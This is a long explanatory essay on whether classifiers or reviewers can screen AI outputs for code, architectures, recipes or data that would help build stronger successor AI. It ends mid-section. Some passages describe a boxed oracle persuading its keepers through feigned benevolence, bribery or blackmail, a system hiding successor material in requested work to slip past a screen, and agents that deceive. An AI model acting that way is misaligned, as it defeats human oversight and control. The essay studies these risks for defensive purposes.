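# Screening AI Outputs for Content That Would Build More Capable AI Systems

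## Why screen an AI's outputs for the makings of a stronger AI?

An output screen is an automatic or human check on whether an AI system's output may reach the person who asked for it. Developers already limit what their models will do in a few dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, mentions safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. AI development is a candidate for similar limits because an AI can write the code, model designs, training methods and datasets that someone uses to build a more capable AI. Anthropic has tried this too. Its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 mentions safeguards on the development of frontier models, the most capable ones. It is an open question whether classifiers or human reviewers can reliably recognise such output.

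Suppose a company runs a system that only answers questions. It has no internet access, cannot run programs and keeps no memory between conversations. A customer asks for a better way to train a language model on a fixed budget. The system replies with two pages explaining which data to mix and in what proportions, what the model should learn to predict, and how strongly to adjust it at each stage. The customer rents processors, follows the instructions, and a month later has a model that beats the original at most tasks. The customer then connects the new model to a web browser and lets it work unattended. The original system stayed within its limits throughout, because they restricted only its own actions, and it was the customer who built and deployed the new model.

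### Systems limited for safety

The question-answerer in this example is a restricted system, meaning that its makers have deliberately limited its domain, knowledge or ability to act to make it safer to use. The customer's new model is a successor system, an AI built wholly or partly from the outputs of a less general or less capable AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to restrict an AI. Its makers can confine its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, keep it from planning far ahead, or have a second AI check its proposed actions.

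An older proposal is to build an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The obvious precaution is to box the oracle by cutting it off from everything except a channel for questions and answers. Even a perfect box must let the answers out, however. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might use them to persuade its keepers to give it more control, by feigning benevolence or through bribery or blackmail, or to nudge events towards its own release. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

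In those scenarios the oracle itself escapes. But it can also stay in its box permanently while someone outside uses its answers to build a successor system that is an agent, an AI that plans and acts towards a goal. The oracle doesn't need to be persuasive for this to happen, because a correct and useful answer to a technical question is enough.

Bengio and colleagues propose a more elaborate restricted system called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly to guard against overconfident predictions. The system learns to explain what it observes and has no goals, and Bengio and colleagues argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. They also try to keep agency from emerging by accident, for instance by using a fixed training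 objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world.

The Scientist AI proposal explicitly includes AI research among the system's uses. Besides speeding up science and checking the actions of less trustworthy agents, a Scientist AI would help people build superintelligent AIs more safely. The proposal describes using agents for that job as particularly dangerous, presumably because an agent with goals could shape its successor to suit them. This is a serious argument for preferring a passive tool if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway.

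A Scientist AI would also, by design, produce material for building stronger AI. The argument for its safety covers only the system itself, not what people build with it. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that some operators may deliberately deploy self-preserving AI because they underrate the danger, think the gains are worth it, or want such systems to replace humanity. Such an operator could ask a Scientist AI the same questions as a careful laboratory and get the same answers. A screen that blocked every answer about machine learning would stop that operator, but it would also rule out one of the main reasons for building the system.

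### Three routes to a successor system

The most direct route is that a user asks for such content, as the customer did above. A screen can then use both the request and the answer, and the request often reveals the purpose, as when a user writes that they want to train a model to outdo the current leaders. Users who want to hide their purpose will leave it out, and the screen then has to rely almost entirely on the answer. A student's exercise with a tiny model and a laboratory's plan for a very large one can use the same textbook methods, so recognising the subject matter is not enough. The reviewer also needs some estimate of how much the answer adds to what the user could already do.

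A system might also hide the makings of a successor in work that someone requested for another reason, by adding extra routines to a long program or planting examples in a dataset. The request is honest, so it gives no warning. A screen has to compare the output with the request and account for anything extra. This is harder if the reviewer is a worse programmer than the system, as may be the case. The importance of this risk depends on whether the restriction has worked, because a system that really has no goals has no reason to smuggle anything. But Bengio and colleagues point to experiments showing that AI agents can deceive people and pursue goals that no operator specified. Screening for smuggled material protects developers who believe a system is passive and could be mistaken.

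AI outputs can also contribute to a successor that nobody intended to build. Suppose that over a year, several teams ask a system for a faster way to load data, a cleaner collection of worked mathematics problems, a program that spots faults in training runs, and a fix for a model that loses track of long documents. Each output is harmless by itself, and a reviewer who passes them all has made no error. Somebody later combines them and finds that together they train better models than any of the teams had before. A screen that judges one output at a time can't catch this, however accurate it is. It would need a record of earlier outputs, across users and perhaps across companies, and a rule for deciding when ordinary improvements add up to too large an advance. The record would raise privacy problems, and the rule would be hard to write because the last improvement may be no more remarkable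 than the first.

### What passes through the screen

The things a screen examines are artifacts, pieces of output that someone can use to build something. For AI development there are four kinds:

- **Code:** a program that calls a question-answering model in a loop, gives it a browser and a notebook, and carries out each step it proposes.
- **An architecture,** the design of a model's network before any training: a specification for a network layer that handles documents ten times as long at the same cost.
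- **A training recipe,** the data mixture, objective, schedule and settings by which someone trains a model: a plan to begin with general text, move on to mathematics and code, and make smaller adjustments towards the end.
- **A dataset:** a hundred thousand worked solutions to programming problems, which a strong model has written for a weaker one to learn from.

The looping program in the list is a scaffold, ordinary code around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. Scaffolds matter a good deal for restricted systems because they need no training. A short program can query an oracle for the next step, carry it out, report the result and query again. Together, the oracle and the program are an agent of sorts, even though the oracle only answers questions. The programming solutions are material for distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires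 some of the other's abilities. In distillation, the useful content is spread over many thousands of examples, none of which needs to look unusual.

All four kinds are often dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and dangerous ends, and inspecting the artifact doesn't reveal how it will be used. The worked solutions could train a programming tutor for schools or improve the coding skills of a much more general model.

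### How a classifier decides

An automatic screen usually relies on a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled harmless or dangerous until it can tell the two apart reasonably well. The classifier gives each new text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the text more closely resembles the dangerous examples. The operator then picks a threshold. If it is 0.8, the screen stops an answer that scores 0.85 and releases one that scores 0.6. When an answer is stopped, the system may refuse the request or fall back to a weaker model.

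The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues want to build from Scientist AI follows a similar pattern. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to various harms, then allow or forbid the action according to how much risk people will tolerate. The estimate is harder to make for artifacts, since the harm depends on what somebody later does with the text.

Two rates describe how well a screen works. Recall is the share of dangerous outputs that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an output usually raises both. To improve one without worsening the other, the developer needs a classifier that better separates dangerous outputs from harmless ones. Human reviewers seldom give numerical scores, but developers can measure their recall and false positive rate in the same way.

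What these rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are truly dangerous. The share of flags that are correct is

(recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

In a hypothetical example, a system produces a million outputs, of which 100 are dangerous, a base rate of one in 10,000. A screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the dangerous outputs. It also flags about 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, about one flag in 12 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless output in 11,000.

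The calculation assumes that someone can label outputs as dangerous or harmless, both to train the classifier and to grade it. That assumption is shaky for a training recipe, and it fails for pieces that add up to a successor, because no single piece is dangerous on its own.

### How far models already speed up AI research

Screening could wait if AI systems contributed little to AI research. Anthropic tracks their contribution under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for increasingly capable models. One threshold in the policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

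By August 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month lists an updated version of the threshold. Publicly, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had seen the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

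Later estimates rose, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI). The estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. It reaches about 1.9 times when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted.

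The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's estimate for well-defined tasks.

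The estimate is imprecise. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The threshold concerns only acceleration that comes from AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, the acceleration from AI is 1.8 times, slightly below the threshold.

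In its newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day later, the company told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based that determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner considers the two statements compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

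Others think the card is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the card's decisions on biological risk and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objects to the decision not to apply the threshold to the new model. He reports that Ajeya Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own reading of its report and of Anthropic's policy.

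Either way, the speedup is for Anthropic's own staff, who have permission to ask openly for code and training methods. They also have unreleased models and far more computing power to run them on. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public. A customer with the same answers and a few rented processors would probably get a much smaller speedup.

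## What exactly would a screen have to detect?

Before anyone can train a classifier or brief a reviewer, somebody has to write down which outputs count as dangerous. "Anything that would help build a more capable AI" is too broad, because it covers nearly all competent work on machine learning and a good deal of ordinary programming. A usable rule has to name something a screen can check. There are five plausible candidates:

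- Topic: the output explains how to design or train a large model, or contains code or data for doing so.
- Stated purpose: the request or the output, including any comments in the code, mentions the aim of making an AI more capable or cheaper to build.
- Scale: the request or the output names more than a set amount of computing, for instance a training run above 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) or a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.
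- Added capability: with this output the user could build a noticeably better system, or the same system noticeably more cheaply, than with the tools and knowledge available elsewhere.
- Generality: the system that someone builds with the output could handle tasks in many unrelated fields.

The two figures for scale come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes them as limits above which inspectors would monitor training runs and chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their peak speed they would take roughly two weeks to perform 10^22 operations.

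A screen can check topic, stated purpose and scale by reading the request and the answer. Added capability and generality depend on what the user could get elsewhere and what they go on to build, and those facts are outside the text.

### Three pieces of code

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts to improve, and adds a function that scores each new version. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores the edited programs, keeping promising ones as starting points for further edits.

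One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a low-level program for AI chips, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides each large multiplication into smaller tiles to balance arithmetic against the movement of data, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two figures. The figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. Since the rule only changes how the kernel divides the work, it makes Gemini faster to train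 but no more capable.

The second artifact comes from the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It started as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, an agent from an archive of earlier versions studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks in existing software projects, up from 20.0% at the start.

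The language model never changed during this process, and the edits to the scaffold were fairly ordinary. They let the agent view selected lines and replace a piece of text, where before it had to handle whole files. They also let it attempt a task several times and have another model pick the best attempt. The gains were not specific to one model. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

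The third artifact is an invented but ordinary bug fix. A data loader reads training files and passes their contents to a model in batches. A programmer training a language model notices that the loader throws away the last, partly filled batch of every file, and an AI fixes the bug by correcting one line.

A restricted system that writes code could produce any of these artifacts, though AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are not themselves restricted. A good screening rule would presumably flag the kernel rule and the agent code, or at least send them to a reviewer, and let the bug fix through. The table applies each criterion to the code and the request that prompted it.

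| Criterion | Kernel rule | Evolved agent code | Data-loader fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Unclear: matrix arithmetic on an AI chip | No: file editing and repeated attempts | Yes: code for training a language model |
| Stated purpose | Only if the user mentions Gemini's training | Yes in the request for improvements, perhaps not in the request for code | No |
| Scale | No | No | No |
| Added capability | Yes in 2025, but small | Yes against its starting point, mixed against public agents | No |
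| Generality | Depends on the model that uses it | Unclear: the main tests covered only coding | Depends on the model that uses it |

### Why the verdicts differ

Screening by topic would get these cases nearly backwards, because the bug fix is about training a language model, while the agent's new code deals with files and text and resembles ordinary software. Another AlphaEvolve product is even harder to recognise. It is a short formula that Google uses to assign jobs in its data centres by comparing the processing power and memory a job needs with what a machine has free. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Nothing in the formula concerns AI, though some of the recovered resources may well go to training it.

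A screen that relies on stated purpose depends on what the user chooses to write. The kernel team's objective was a shorter running time, which engineers want from any program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the purpose is plain when an agent looks through its logs for ways to improve itself. But the agent then receives its own proposal as a problem statement, such as a request to let an editing tool show selected lines, which could come from anyone.

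Some newer agents make this harder. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. The user wants to repair some software, and the agent modifies itself along the way.

A rule based on scale would allow all three artifacts, even though Google applied one of them to a model as large as Gemini. The kernel rule contains tile sizes but no total for the training run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used existing models over the internet for about two weeks without training anything. Much of the research behind large models is also small-scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites work by Peter Barnett which found that around half of the innovations in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than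 eight H100s provide, well under the 16-chip line. Scher also notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a serious developer needs large runs eventually. Those runs help an inspector who can monitor the chips, but a user can leave the hardware out of a request to an AI system.

Added capability is the closest of the five to what people worry about, but it is hard to apply because reviewers could defend opposite verdicts depending on what they compare the output with. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points over a starting agent that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept simple. But its best version only roughly matched the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, so a user could have downloaded something about as good. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the evolved agent far surpassed Aider,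 a well-established open-source agent.

The comparison also changes with time. In 2025, only Google could get a kernel improvement from AlphaEvolve. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run the system on their own code. A similar rule from a restricted system would therefore add less today than it would have in 2025.

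Even with a fixed comparison, someone has to decide how much improvement is too much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If time saved counts as computation saved, a 1% saving equals about three days of that progress, and most people would allow it. About 110 such savings, compounded, would equal a year of progress.

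A reviewer doesn't necessarily do better by testing each output before releasing it, either. The Darwin Gödel Machine twice produced a version that scored worse than its parent, in rounds 4 and 56 of the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues report that later versions on the same path outperformed all their predecessors. A reviewer testing for added capability at the time would have found that these two versions made the agent worse.

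Generality is hard to judge for a different reason. The kernel rule and the bug fix are as general as the model they end up being used for, and a reviewer may not know which model that is. The agent's main tests covered only programming, but people use programming to build AI systems for every other purpose. Predicting what a finished system could do from its design is a large problem in itself.

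Combining the criteria doesn't help much with these cases. A screen that flagged anything that met any one criterion would block the bug fix, and one that required both topic and scale would pass everything in the table. A classifier could weigh all five criteria and would probably work better than either rule, but it still wouldn't have the facts that are missing from the text.

### Dual-use code is the normal case

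Most of these difficulties arise because programmers build machine-learning systems from shared parts, and those parts carry little information about the finished system.

Novikov and colleagues give an example in which AlphaEvolve improves a program that trains an image classifier. The proposed edits add layers to the network and replace its optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network after each error, with a popular variant that discourages extreme network settings. That variant would also work for training a language model. The program's number of categories can be changed and its pictures come from elsewhere, so it could train a tumour classifier on scans that doctors have marked as healthy or cancerous, or a beach classifier on holiday photographs.

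Whole architectures carry over as well. Novikov and colleagues note that most modern neural networks are transformers, from large language models to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that trains a transformer to find tumours in tissue images. The program cuts each image into patches, turns the patches into lists of numbers, passes them through the network, compares the prediction with a pathologist's label, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. A programmer can make it train a language model with a fairly short edit, replacing the patches with fragments of text and the label with the next fragment. The layers, the optimizer and the code that spreads work across many chips can stay mostly the same.

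The remaining differences are the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of chips. Someone can set all three after the program has been screened. The hospital's honest request and a request from someone planning a general model could therefore produce almost the same file.

Some artifacts have an obvious purpose. A collection of labelled tissue images is of little use outside medical work, while a full training recipe that specifies trillions of words of web text, code and mathematics is plainly meant for a general model. But a developer can ask for the recipe in parts, and each part looks much the same whether it is meant for a specialized model or a general one.

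For the Darwin Gödel Machine, even knowing how an output would be used would not be enough to classify it. Zhang and colleagues chose programming as the task because an agent has to program to rewrite its own code. They assume that an agent that is better at repairing other people's software will also be better at improving itself. If they are right, a company that wants the first ability will also get the second. Their dual-use statement mentions that the system could create harmful code, but a screen for successor systems would also have to cover code that is not harmful in itself.

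### Borrowing a definition from policy

People who want to regulate AI research also have to separate the dangerous part from the rest, so a screen might borrow their definition. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on this distinction for recursive self-improvement with an initial grant of $875,000. When it launched the project, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by project lead Krystal Jackson, addresses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

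On an ordinary reading, a configuration includes the model, its tools, its permissions and whatever happens to its output. A single output shows very little of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also describes monitoring for systems that can modify their own behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine is such a system, but a screen could detect this only with information that the file an agent was editing belonged to that agent.

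In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, the commentator Simon Lermen defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly, requiring that a system understand its own workings, modify itself directly and get fast feedback. A model that noticed its working memory was too small and enlarged it would qualify, but one that did research on a black box would not. By that standard, the kernel rule is routine development. The Darwin Gödel Machine is at most a partial case because it can read and rewrite its scaffold but not the model inside.

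Any definition based on self-modification is too narrow for a screen, because a customer can use an AI system's advice to build its successor without the system changing.

MIRI's draft treaty comes closer, because it covers research by people as well as by machines. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. They define ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, if these would significantly raise capabilities towards that level or dramatically cut the computing required. They also cover training methods that could escape monitoring and advances in the manufacture and design of AI chips. Research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it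 does not advance general capabilities.

All three artifacts in the table would probably pass, because the bug fix is trivial, a 1% saving is not dramatic, and the agent code is not a training method. The draft's separate definition of methods for creating frontier models also leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a trained model's parameters. This gap is substantial because scaffold changes alone more than doubled the agent's SWE-bench score. It matters less in the treaty than it would in a screen, because the treaty also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which limits the models anyone could put in a scaffold.

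Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" describe the effects of research, which Scher's later paper describes as inherently difficult to predict. For borderline cases, the treaty sets up a research division that can interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundaries. Its staff could ask the hospital what its program was for and check again when the hospital bought more chips. An output screen has only one request and one answer to go on, and the exemption for medical work depends on facts that aren't in the hospital's code.

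Novelty might be easier to check. Scher gives the example of an automated review finding that some code contains a new training algorithm. The treaty would include a list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a screen could compare an output with such a list without forecasting anything. It would still miss familiar methods used at a larger scale, and improvements that don't involve training, such as the agent code.

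The clause on chip design is even easier to apply, because it covers any AI chip that is "more performant or more efficient", however small the gain. AlphaEvolve produced an output that fits when it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, writing the change in Verilog, a standard language for hardware design. A screen with information about the chip's purpose could correctly flag that output under the draft. But Novikov and colleagues report that Google's ordinary design software, at a later stage, found the same improvement independently.

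## Can a reviewer tell from a design how capable the result will be?

To judge added capability, a reviewer must look at code, an architecture or a training recipe and predict what a system built from it could do, before anyone has built one. AI developers face the same problem when they choose which ideas to try in an expensive training run, and researchers have measured how well people and models make these predictions.

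### How loss falls with computing

Developers' main forecasting tool is the scaling law, a formula for how a design improves as its developer spends more computation on training. It tracks loss, which for a language model measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. When researchers train one design at several sizes and plot loss against the number of operations, the points usually lie close to a curve on which loss falls as a power of computing:

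L(C) = a·C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, a sets the overall level of the loss, and α sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. With α = 0.05, using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting amount.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the fuller form that most researchers use:

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and d is the amount of training data. The irreducible loss, ε, remains however large the model grows, because text is never perfectly predictable. Training takes about 6pd operations. If a developer splits a fixed budget of operations optimally between p and d, the loss above ε again falls as a power of the amount of computing.

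A complete training recipe contains p and d but not the other constants, which describe how a design behaves on a particular body of text. Researchers find those constants by training models and fitting the curve to the results, so a reviewer could look them up only for a design that somebody has already measured.

### Two designs whose curves cross

Suppose a reviewer compares two hypothetical designs. Design A has a loss of 10·C^(−0.05) and design B has a loss of 12·C^(−0.06), where C is the number of operations in units of 10^15. For simplicity, neither loss has an irreducible part.

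| Training computation | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 operations | 6.31 | 6.91 |
| 8.3 × 10^22 operations | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 10^26 operations | 2.82 | 2.63 |

In a test at 10^19 operations, A does better, and B would need about 4.5 times as much computation to match it. At 10^26 operations, B does better, and A would need about four times as much computation to catch up. The sixteen H100 chips from MIRI's draft treaty would finish the small test in roughly 20 minutes but would take nearly 400 years to do the large run.

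To find where two such curves meet, set a·C^(−α) equal to b·C^(−β) and solve for C:

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

The design that loses the small test eventually wins if it starts from a higher level (b > a) but improves faster (β > α). In the example, C* is 1.2^100, or about 8.3 × 10^7 units.

The power of 100 in that answer makes the crossing point very hard to estimate. If B's exponent were 0.058 instead of 0.06, the curves would cross near 8 × 10^24 operations, about a hundred times higher, and if it were 0.062, they would cross near 4 × 10^21. Even a 1% error in the ratio b/a moves the crossing by a factor of 2.7. A reviewer can't get the exponents from reading the two designs, and small tests give only approximate values.

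### Evidence from past advances

The gains from some real advances do grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced this gain, they took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the normalization layers and the method of encoding word order. Most accounted for less than a factor of two each, and all of them together for less than a factor of ten. Other inventions they took from the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

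They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap widened as the models improved because their curves of loss against computation had different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of about 10^22 operations and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early kind of transformer.

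Their other scale-dependent advance is a change of training recipe. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computation to increase a model's size much faster than its training data. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, which is now called the Chinchilla rule, after their model. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the difference grows at larger scales. By 2023, the change had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Lourie and colleagues note that developers who followed the earlier advice under-trained their models. Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion from small experiments, even though they had far more evidence than a reviewer with a single recipe would have.

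Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times, while the earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large. The figures are extrapolated a long way from very small models, and they are sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which better tuning might improve.

The results also don't show a crossing like the one between A and B. Transformers were already ahead at the smallest sizes, so a small test would have picked the right winner but badly underestimated its lead. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they don't demonstrate one. Underestimating the lead is still a serious problem for screening, because the reviewer is supposed to judge how much an artifact adds.

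A reviewer also can't simply multiply the known gains of a design's parts to get its total gain. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the whole set of changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer and got a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain at small scale was 7.9.

An artifact's value depends on who receives it, because better algorithms tend to help more at large scale. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias as established and considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping once the developer lacks the computation to exploit them. If something like this holds, the same architecture file could be almost useless to a customer with a few rented chips and very valuable to a large company.

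### Testing a design at small scale

A reviewer who can't judge a design by reading it might train a small version. According to Lourie and colleagues, this works better than its reputation suggests, but it takes many runs because small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

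When Lourie and colleagues tried four settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 they could see one but their estimate was imprecise, and with 256 their estimate was accurate. A reviewer who trained an unfamiliar architecture only a few times could easily mistake a good design with poor settings for a poor design.

Lourie and colleagues also tried their approach on an old dispute about where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. The original design put them after each block's addition step (post-norm), and later designs moved them before the block (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,535 models with up to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter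 runs, and pre-norm did better across the sizes they tested.

Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on what was assumed about irreducible loss. If each design has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually does better, but if both have the same one, pre-norm stays ahead. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm anyway because it was easier to tune and better where they had data, which was a sensible choice for a developer. But comparing two designs that differ only in the position of a layer took more than a thousand runs, and the extrapolation alone still didn't show which was better.

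### From loss to abilities

Reviewers need to know what a system can do, and even an accurate forecast of loss is an imperfect guide to that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier examples of models with identical loss but substantially different abilities, and of translation systems whose output got worse while their loss kept improving.

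Capability is easier to predict under controlled conditions. The 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues build on evidence that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their architectures differ. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training computation when the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed. Developers can meet these conditions when comparing their own models, but a reviewer can't assume that a user will, and a recipe with a new data mixture doesn't meet the requirement that the data be the same.

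The newest method addresses another obstacle. Small models often score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests gradually easier, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with both hint size and model size. They fitted one formula to both and used it to predict a large model's score with no hint.

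In their main test, they used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how a model trained with 10^23 would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model scored 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that, while the forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

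This advance might help an inspector or a developer predict when a dangerous ability will appear. But someone who has only the design can't use it, because the forecaster must already have trained several smaller models of the same family and must have a benchmark with worked answers for that ability.

Scaffolds fall outside these methods altogether. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came without any training, so no loss curve could have predicted them.

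### Can experts pick the better idea?

A reviewer may not need a formula if experience gives them a feel for what works. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and removed the results from the descriptions. They then asked which idea had scored better on more benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair was newer than the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, so the model couldn't just remember the outcome.

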